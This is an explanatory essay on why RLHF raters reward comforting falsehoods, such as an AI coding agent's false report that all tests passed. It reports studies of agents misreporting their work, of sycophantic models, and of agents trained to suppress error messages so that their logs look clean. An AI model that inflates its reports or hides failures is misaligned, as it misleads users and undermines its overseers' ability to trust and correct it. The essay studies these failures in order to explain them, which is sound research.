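# Why human raters reward comforting falsehoods they cannot verify in AI outputs

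## How human ratings train a model, and where a comforting falsehood gets in

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgement. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that seems better, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers like the ones people picked. This works well when people can tell which answer is better. It can go wrong when one answer is false but comforting and hard to check, because a person who picks it helps train the assistant to give more like it.

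Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to repair a program. The agent makes two attempts, and each leaves two tests failing. It ends one attempt with the report "All tests passed." and the other with "Two tests failed and I could not fix them." A rater, meaning anyone who judges AI answers, reads both reports on a web page, has no way to run the tests, and picks "All tests passed." The rater need not be vain or careless to make this choice, since anyone who took both reports at their word would conclude that only the first attempt worked.

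Reports like the false one occur in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and 69% overstated success. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that gave the number of files checked and reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. Another agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done."

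Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found that agents had misreported their own work in 23% of 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent. That share grew over time even as such episodes became rarer overall. Agents did better in the small controlled runs of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which gave fourteen agent set-ups small programs that offered a tempting shortcut. In twelve runs, most never took the shortcut while reporting the job as done. The studies count different things, so their figures do not really conflict. Neither study shows that ratings caused the false reports. Tang and colleagues suggest only that current rewards may favour replies that announce completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure.

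### From a comparison to a trained model

The method for training a model on such choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it in three steps.

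1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.
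3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Researchers call the model under adjustment the policy.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters. If the raters tended to pick false reports of success, the policy will earn a higher score for writing them.

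Newer training adds more stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running the tests. That would catch the broken code in the example, but it might well miss the false sentence about the code, because the program checks only the code itself. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the work and the model's report on it separately.

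The reward model receives very little information from the rater. Some rating pages offer eight degrees of preference, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce these to a choice of one answer over the other. The rater's reason is lost, so a click for the clearer answer looks the same as a click for the more cheerful one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative.

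Most reward models turn these clicks into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. The formula sets the probability that a rater prefers A to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's reward increases relative to the other answer's. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the settings that make the recorded choices most probable. To do this, they minimise −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) across the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

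The formula also gives the reward gap for a known win rate. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the best fit has P = 0.6, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. A 90% win rate gives a gap of about 2.2. Adding ten points to both rewards changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no point on it stands for "true". An answer's reward reflects how strongly these raters would prefer it to other answers. If a false answer wins more than half of its comparisons with a true one, a reward model that fits the data gives the false answer the higher score.

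### Who the raters are

Ratings depend on who compares the answers and what information they have. Crowdworkers do this for pay, often through a specialist vendor. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors using a screening test, and said that the result matched the preferences of this group and the researchers rather than human values in general. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies at each turn. They mostly let the workers decide what helpfulness meant. Workers told to prefer honest replies may still have no way to check which reply is honest, and Bai and colleagues thought that techniques other than pure human feedback might train honesty better.

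Still, models trained on crowdworkers' choices have become more truthful in some respects. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement can't all be attributed to the ratings, because InstructGPT was also trained to imitate written examples.

Experts know the field, so an experienced programmer may notice that a report of passing tests omits the command used to run them. But an expert who sees only the report is not much better placed than a crowdworker to judge whether the tests passed, because neither has seen the results.

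Users rate answers in the course of their own work, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two replies. They often have the program at hand and could run it before rating, but they don't have to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Tests on a small group of users had looked good, though some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The update included several other changes, so the case does not isolate the effect of the user ratings.

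Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models. Developers also use AI systems as judges, and the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. Any claim about how human raters shaped a current assistant is therefore partly guesswork.

### What counts as a comforting falsehood

A comforting falsehood is a false statement that makes things sound better for the reader or the task than they are. Examples are "All tests passed" when two tests failed, and "Your scan was clear" when it showed a shadow.

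Comforting falsehoods overlap with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user who needs correcting. Definitions of sycophancy vary, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies the word to any case where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. An assistant that tells a proud founder that a hopeless business plan will make money is both being sycophantic and telling a comforting falsehood. But the developer in the example expressed no opinion, so the assistant wasn't agreeing with one when it said "All tests passed". Sycophancy can also be uncomforting, as when an assistant goes along with a user's mistaken belief that their savings are gone. Many experiments measure agreement with an opinion the user has stated, so their results apply only partly to false good news.

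Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest error depends on how it came about. An agent can report success because it misread a log, for example. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, grades deception, ordinary error and tool failure separately. In one of its cases, an agent announced "All tests passing" after leaving the faulty file untouched, and the visible tests never exercised the fault. The grader marked this as deception. But a rater who misses the falsehood gives a lie and an honest error the same rating. Honest errors should go in both directions, with some agents reporting failure when the work had succeeded. If raters reward only the mistaken reports of success, training can bias a model's errors towards good news without any intent to deceive.

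Punishing warmth would not fix the problem, because a true answer can also be kind. Yang and colleagues sketch how a faithful report might describe a software plugin that had passed a test against a stand-in for the real program. The report would share the good news by giving the test and its result, then add that nobody had yet checked the plugin in the real program.

### When the falsehood wins

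A small model shows how much a failure to check can explain. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. A rater compares a comforting false answer with an unwelcome true one. Let d, the detection rate, be the chance that the rater notices the falsehood. Let c be the chance that a rater who has not noticed it picks the false answer, and k the chance that a rater who has noticed it picks the false answer anyway. Then

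P(false answer wins) = dk + (1 − d)c

If 30% of raters notice the falsehood (d = 0.3), and the false answer is preferred by 70% of those who miss it (c = 0.7) and 10% of those who notice it (k = 0.1), it wins 52% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.49 + 0.03). Optimisation can later enlarge this narrow majority. If the detection rate doubles to 0.6, the false answer wins only 34% of the time. With these values of c and k, the break-even point is a detection rate of one third.

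If c = 0.5 and k = 0, raters who miss the falsehood choose at random and raters who notice it always reject it. The formula becomes (1 − d)/2, which cannot exceed one half even if nobody notices the falsehood. Failure to check therefore cannot give the falsehood a majority by itself. The raters who miss it must also lean towards it, or some of those who notice it must choose it anyway.

| d | c | k | False answer wins | Its reward minus the true answer's |
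|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 52% | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 34% | −0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 35% | −0.62 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 64% | +0.58 |

Better checking would not fix the problem in the bottom row. If both c and k are above one half, the false answer wins at every detection rate, so raters would reward it even if they caught every falsehood.

When the two answers are work reports, a rater who believes both has a good reason to prefer the attempt that succeeded, so c can be well above one half even if the rater has no weakness for flattery. The value of c also reflects every other difference between the answers. "All tests passed" is shorter than an account of two failures and sounds more competent, and a high c would not show which of these features led the rater to choose it.

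An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose c is still 0.7 and k is still 0.1, but raters catch 90% of the falsehoods on easy topics and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The false answer wins 40% of the time overall, which looks safe, but it wins 64% of the time on hard topics. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of topic will penalise falsehoods on easy topics and reward them on hard ones. This calculation also leaves out raters who wrongly suspect the true answer, and including them would make the false answer win more often.

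Researchers disagree about where the problem lies, and they hold three main views. The first is that raters cannot check most claims and so reward whatever looks right, which makes the problem chiefly one of low d. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case, arguing that people can be misled and that models can therefore game their ratings. The second view is that raters respond to the outcome a message describes. This is a claim about c, and also about k if good news still appeals to raters after they learn it is false. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this view by replacing the actual outcome in the Bradley-Terry formula with the one the rater believes in. The third view is that ratings are mostly sound, with d high enough and c and k low enough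 for the false answer usually to lose, and that models pick up the habit elsewhere in training. Its main support is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which studied sycophancy in three families of open models and found the behaviour largely in place by the end of SFT, before training on preferences had begun.

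## The view that raters cannot check and reward what looks right

On the first view, raters reward comforting falsehoods because they don't know enough to reject them. The rater who picked "All tests passed." wanted working code and would have rejected that report after seeing the two failures. Without the test results, the rater could judge it only by signs that usually accompany truth, such as a confident tone, fluent writing, plenty of detail and agreement with what the rater already believed.

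A confident tone is some evidence that an answer is right. People who know a subject tend to sound surer of it, and language models have shown the same tendency. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested several models on questions where guessing would have scored 25%, and found that answers worded with certainty were right 53% of the time and answers worded with doubt 32%. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore have had good reason to pick the confident answer. But a model can sound confident about anything, and if raters reward the tone, training will produce more of it whether or not the answers are right.

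In the small model above, this view means that d is low and k is close to zero. It also requires c to exceed one half. The signs would push c above that level because a false report of success can sound complete and certain, while a true account of a failure often has gaps and qualifications. Comfort itself plays no part in this explanation, so raters should prefer a confident false alarm to hesitant but true good news just as readily.

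### Confidence, detail and citations

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, directly tested how confidence affects raters. They instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid the instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another marked their errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. With refusals excluded, the crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones. The researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers (24.6%) than in the cautious ones (12.5%), partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Confidence misled the raters here because the tone came from an instruction and so was a poor guide to what the model knew.

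Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language than in those written in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%), but the crowdworkers marked about the same share in both.

This experiment complicates the claim that raters *cannot* check, because Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings across the experiments were just over £13 an hour, which implies about three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who corrected labels drafted by an AI showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A defender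 of the view can fairly reply that raters still lack any knowledge they have no time to get. If so, giving raters access to a source may not be enough.

Length and detail also raise trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, report that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. In a much larger project on persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's political attitudes more than elite debaters did, even after the debaters had trained against the AI. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and the AI 294. When the researchers held the AI to human length and typing speed, its 4.1-percentage-point lead over the trained debaters fell to zero.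 This is only indirect evidence that raters reward detail, because the limit changed length and speed together, and changing someone's mind about a policy is not the same as winning a rating.

Raters seem to favor irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones, even though a reader can follow a citation to check it. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing AI assistants that search the web, and checked the citations in about 800 of the conversations. In a correlational analysis, it then added citation counts to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27.

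Researchers seem to be less swayed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices between answers to scientific questions by 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources. More citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning (by 3.5 points per standard deviation), while a more varied set raised it by 1.8 points. In a second, much smaller dataset, annotators with PhD-level training penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. These results are roughly what the missing-knowledge view predicts for people who can check. But the researchers differed from the Search Arena voters in expertise and subject as well as access, and annotators can compare citations with a reference list without opening a source.

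A text does not always need to sound confident for readers to prefer it. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that lay readers consistently preferred AI-written fact-checks, although these scored lower than the human ones on expert measures that included the expression of certainty. The study attributes the preference to clear structure and a neutral tone, which can make a text seem complete and professional even when it lacks rigour.

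### How raters treat expressed doubt

An honest report often includes some doubt. An agent that could not run the tests might write "I think this fixes it, but I couldn't run the tests", and a rater would have to weigh that against "All tests passed."

Older preference datasets show a small penalty for such hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined public datasets from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, and raters preferred plain statements to both. A reward model trained on these datasets ranked the three styles in the same order, but with a far wider gap. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

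Plain statements seem to do well because readers take them as confident. In a trivia game from the same study, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. Other players saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. When the AI's wording matched its accuracy, they made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, five of the first twenty answers were confident and wrong, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. Players used the wording sensibly in both versions, and their success depended on whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy.

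A preference against hedging is sometimes right, since a correct answer is more useful without the hedge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say a good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally an unhedged wrong one. They tested the reward model from the 2024 study and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

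The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalise length so heavily that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers can evidently weaken or even reverse a preference about one surface feature while a preference about another remains. Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty on doubt by removing a pattern linked to hedging from the reward models' internal activity. Their results describe the scores that assistants train against, not the choices of raters, who may have been less severe.

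AI judges can also favor answers that sound certain. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an AI judge rated GPT-4o above the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers.

Raters penalize doubt, but that can explain only some of the comforting falsehoods they reward. "Two tests failed and I could not fix them" is short, plain and free of hedges. If raters still prefer "All tests passed", they must have a reason other than tone, perhaps that it is what they expected to read.

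### Why a rational rater favours expected news

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) explains why news outlets might slant their reports even when readers want only the truth. Poor sources contradict the truth more often than good ones, so a reader who is fairly sure of the truth should trust a source less after it contradicts that belief. In the paper's example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, and a reader who thinks this very unlikely can reasonably conclude that the newspaper is badly informed.

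Some simple numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose good news is true 80% of the time, and a source is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin flip. A perfect source reports good news with probability 0.8 and a coin flip with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

P(perfect, after a good report) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

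P(perfect, after a bad report) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A reader who makes no error and has no wish for good news still judges a source of bad news to be less than half as likely to be reliable as a source of good news.

The effect is stronger when a rater compares two answers. Suppose two such sources disagree about the same medical scan, and one reports that it was clear while the other reports a shadow. With nothing else to separate them, the two reports cancel out and the chance that the scan was clear stays at 80%. A rater who cares only about truth should pick the report of a clear scan every time, and will be right in four comparisons out of five and pick a comforting falsehood in the fifth. So c equals 1 for these falsehoods, even though the rater has no preference for comfort. A reward model trained on such choices would have no examples in which the rater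 picked the bad news.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also worked out how a source that cares about its reputation would respond. In their model, some outlets always know the truth and the rest receive a signal that is usually right. If readers never learn the truth, an ordinary outlet does best by delivering the expected news as often as a perfect outlet would. If the chance of good news is still 80% and an ordinary outlet's signal is right 90% of the time, it would report good news 74% of the time if it were honest, while a perfect outlet would do so 80% of the time. To match the perfect outlet, the ordinary one turns about 23% of its bad signals into good reports. Those bad signals are right 69% of the time, so most of the changes replace a truth with a falsehood. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. Rewards for expected answers would push an AI model in training toward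 the same slant, even if it had no concern for its reputation.

By this argument, raters reward the message they expect, which is comforting only where they expect things to go well. If bad news were true 80% of the time, the two results would swap and the bad report would earn the 0.62. By the same reasoning, a user convinced that their savings are gone should trust an assistant more if it wrongly confirms this. The argument therefore explains false reports of success only if raters expect the work to succeed, and it predicts false alarms wherever they expect trouble.

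This kind of reasoning is also hard to distinguish from wishful thinking. Gentzkow and Shapiro discuss a 1979 experiment in which people found studies of the death penalty more convincing when the results agreed with their own views. A rational reader who doubts surprising results would behave the same way, although psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence of bias. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) separates the two explanations by comparing readers who stated the same prior belief but supported different political parties. People whose pay depended on seeming truthful still slanted their messages towards the reader's party. Thaler argues that appeals to what readers want to believe matter separately from appeals to what they expect, and may account for some earlier findings about slanted news.

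In the reputation model, the expected message loses its entire advantage if the reader later learns the truth. In the coin-flip example, such a reader puts the chance that the source is perfect at 0.67 after a correct report, whether the news was good or bad, and at zero after a wrong one. In the full model, an outlet's slant shrinks as the chance of such a check rises, and disappears once that chance passes some threshold below 100%. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite as evidence weather forecasts, which show little bias, and local sports columnists, who don't unduly favour the home team in their predictions. If the model applies to AI training, collecting ratings after the outcome is known would remove this particular reward for saying what raters expect. Checking only some of the answers might be enough, though the model gives no figure for how many.

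### What better evidence would change

If raters reward comforting falsehoods because they lack knowledge, a rater who sees the test results should reject the false report, and most of that reward should disappear. But the evidence has to help the rater tell true from false, and more text from the AI often doesn't. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, though only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did.

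Two other studies suggest that extra reading material helps people less than one might hope. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using AI explanations or retrieved passages remained overconfident when they were wrong, and those who took longer were hardly more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. However, Steyvers and colleagues report that people judged the accuracy of answers better when the wording of the explanations matched the model's real confidence.

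The closest test of this view is Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley's *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI chose one and placed it. The AI picked the right piece about 36% of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each move, and different groups saw different evidence about the same moves.

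| Evidence | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus doubt on the wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus doubt wherever the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who had only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Seeing the board cut their acceptance of wrong moves by about three fifths. It barely changed how confident they thought the AI sounded (83 out of 100, compared with 86), so they still noticed the tone but followed it less. This strongly supports the view that people rely on tone when they have nothing better.

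Expressions of doubt worked almost as well as the board, but only when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them to incorrect moves. When the expressions of doubt followed the AI's own uncertainty, people also rejected many correct moves. Honest hedging is therefore a weak remedy as long as models are poor at detecting their own errors.

Even with the board in view, people accepted 30% of the wrong moves. They also accepted fewer correct moves than before, so part of the improvement came from general wariness. The remaining errors could come from misreading the board or from wanting the puzzle to progress. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody had to choose between a welcome report and an unwelcome one.

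## The view that raters reward the outcome a message describes

The second view is that raters respond to the situation a message describes, and give higher ratings when that situation is better. Someone who rates a work report, for example, usually cares more about the work than about the wording.

This pattern could arise because raters infer from the message what probably happened and score that, or because they like whoever brings good news. The difference matters because evidence that a report is false changes what a rater thinks happened, but the rater may still like whoever brought the news.

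### Scoring what probably happened

Lang and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did, such as a log of its commands. Every possible course of events has a true value, called its return. The rater can't tell which course of events took place, and so averages over those that could have produced the log:

believed return of a log = Σ P(events, given the log) × return(events)

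Here P is the rater's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. The rater then chooses between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with believed returns in place of rewards. The formula multiplies the gap between the believed returns by a positive number, β, which sets how consistently the rater picks the log with the higher one. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and logs that depend only on what happened, standard RLHF favours the agent with the highest average believed return. An agent can raise that average by doing better work or by producing logs that make its work look better.

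The paper defines two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing an agent with a reference agent. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, raters overestimate its results by more than they do the reference agent's and also believe its return is higher. It shows *overjustification* if, on average, raters underestimate its results by less, but its true return is lower because it has given up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires intent on the agent's part.

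If the agent that training favours differs from the truly best one, it must show at least one of these faults. The reason is simple arithmetic, since on average

believed return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

The agent that training favours has a higher believed return than the best agent but a lower true return. Raters must therefore overestimate its return more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the best agent.

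### A clean log after a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working copy of CUDA is worth 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r points, because the user would rather know about it.

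Let the rater's suspicion, s, be the probability they assign to a hidden failure after reading a log that mentions only the drivers.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | 1 − s(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error shown | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
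| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −4 − r | 1 − s(5 + r) |

Hiding a failure pays if 1 − s(5 + r) is greater than −4, which is the same as

s < 5 / (5 + r)

If the penalty for hiding an error is r = 1, the rater must be more than 83% sure of a cover-up before valuing the honest log above the clean one. A rater who thinks a cover-up is as likely as not values the clean log at −2 and the honest log at −4, although a hidden failure is really worth −5. With β = 1, this rater chooses the clean log 88% of the time. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold to 50% at r = 5 and 10% at r = 45. A rater who does not mind hidden errors (r = 0) values the clean log more at any level of suspicion short of certainty.

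Lang and colleagues also trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, in a case where an installation worked half the time. The formula predicted exactly where the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them.

But more suspicion is not always better. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values that log at −4.4 (again with r = 1). Training then favours an agent that attempts the installation in full view, at an average true return of −2.5, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a suspiciously short log. Here the rater's distrust causes overjustification.

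In principle, a developer could correct for what raters cannot see by building the raters' beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had gone wrong, and the agent found the best course of action in three. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the developer could not infer from the rater's choices how much the rater valued success with and without suppression. The correction also requires the developer to know what each rater believes, which in practice nobody does.

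### From logs to reports

The installation log misleads by leaving something out. Lang and colleagues set aside the case where an AI system itself describes the results, such as an agent that assures an investor that their assets are growing. But similar numbers can illustrate the coding agent from the opening example. Suppose working code is worth 10 points, an honestly reported failure −5 and a misreported failure −6. A rater who gives the report "All tests passed" a probability q of being true values it at

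10q − 6(1 − q) = 16q − 6

This is more than −5 whenever q is above 1/16. The rater would therefore prefer "All tests passed" to an honest report of failure unless they were about 94% sure that the tests hadn't passed. With β = 1, a rater who thought "All tests passed" was only 25% likely to be true would still choose it 95% of the time, because only that report leaves some chance that the code works.

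The calculation here shows that a rater can strongly suspect a falsehood and still pick it, even without any liking for comfort. The earlier model does not cover this case, because in it a rater either notices a falsehood or does not. Better detection would help only if it made raters nearly certain, or if they minded false reports much more. If a misreported failure were worth −50 instead of −6, the rater would prefer "All tests passed" only when at least 75% confident that it was true. Instructions on how heavily to penalise a suspected falsehood may therefore matter as much as raters' skill at spotting one.

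A rater who scores outcomes can favour a report of success even when failure is much more likely. On Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument about expected news, a reader who expects failure should instead favour the report of failure. The false report also doesn't have to be more confident, longer or better written than the true one, as it would if raters rewarded whatever looks right. It only has to describe a better outcome and have some chance of being true.

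The account works best when the two answers describe different pieces of work, as with the coding agent's two attempts, one of which could have succeeded where the other failed. But if one answer says a medical scan was clear and the other says it showed a shadow, both describe the same scan, and the rater's choice cannot change the patient's health. A rater who has read both answers and scores only the state of the world should be indifferent between them.

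The problem can return when users rate answers one at a time. A user who gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has nothing to compare it with, and may well rate the news it contains. Across many users, "Your scan was clear" would then collect more approval than "Your scan showed a shadow", whichever was true. In one of Lang and colleagues' mathematical examples, training favours an agent that hides bad luck and accepts a penalty to reveal good luck, although it has no control over either.

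Lang and colleagues' argument is theoretical. They model raters with equations and acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected returns this way. They consider it generous to assume that raters do, and they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

### Disliking the messenger

If people prefer good news even when the choice between answers changes nothing, the reason may be how they feel about the person who delivers it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who only passed on bad news.

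Paterson (2020), writing in a trade magazine, describes an experiment in which participants could win $2 in a drawing. A researcher pulled a slip of paper from a hat, and a second person told the participants whether they had won. The participants could see that the second person had no influence on the result, but those who lost still found that person less likeable.

This goes further than a dislike of critics. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that someone who receives negative feedback can reasonably suspect the reviewer of bias. The losers of a random draw had no such reason to suspect the person who read out the result. They also had no reason to think the announcement was false or the announcer incompetent, so neither explanation based on accuracy applies.

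Other experiments in the series narrowed down the cause. People disliked the messenger but not bystanders, and this dislike differed from their reaction to information they merely disagreed with. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected.

John and colleagues think that people try to make sense of chance events partly by finding someone to hold responsible. Receiving bad news increased people's desire to make sense of things, and prompting that desire increased their dislike of the messenger. People who disliked the messenger more also tended to believe that the messenger had bad motives. According to ZME Science, participants who heard that they had guessed wrong thought the research assistant had been rooting against them. People disliked the messenger less when the researchers let them know that the messenger meant well.

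In these experiments the bad news was true. If raters react to AI systems in the same way, they would penalize the honest answer, and the comforting falsehood would gain by avoiding that penalty. Raters might penalize the honest answer even when they know it is true, which would raise k as well as c. But John and colleagues measured how much people liked a human messenger, and a rater may dislike a messenger and still mark the message as correct. Raters may also be less inclined to suspect a program of hoping for a bad outcome for them.

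The finding about motives suggests that an assistant could reduce the penalty for bad news by making it clear that it is trying to help, which would put true bad news at less of a disadvantage. However, a model can express goodwill, like confidence, whether or not its answer is true.

Sounding sorry may not help either. *Shifting Blame?* reports a laboratory experiment on sharing money in which either the person who decided the split or a spokesperson announced it, and recipients could then punish either of them. Recipients punished more often and more heavily when a spokesperson announced an unfair split and there was room to shift the blame. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while decision makers were more likely to explain why they needed the money, and recipients seemed to punish the regret. Someone chose the unfair split in this game, so the result may not carry over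 to a failed test or a bad scan.

### Patients' ratings of hopeful doctors

Medical researchers have studied ratings of good and bad news in much more serious settings. Their participants rated doctors, not AI answers, and most of the studies varied how good the news was but not whether it was true.

Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed two videos to 100 patients with advanced cancer. In each, an actor playing a doctor spoke for about four minutes with a patient who had received several courses of chemotherapy and was too weak to be a good candidate for more. One doctor said plainly that no further treatments were available. The other added vague remarks about possible future treatments if the patient grew stronger. Both scripts contained five empathic statements, and the actors kept the same posture. Each actor played both doctors,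 in versions shown to different patients, and half the patients saw the more optimistic message first.

The patients scored each doctor's compassion from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). The median was 15 for the more optimistic doctor and 23 for the less optimistic one. When the researchers compared only the first video each patient saw, the medians were 19 and 26. Of the patients, 57 preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the other and 21 had no preference. Before the videos, the patients had shown no significant preference for optimistic over realistic information. What raters say about wanting honesty may therefore not predict which answer they will choose.

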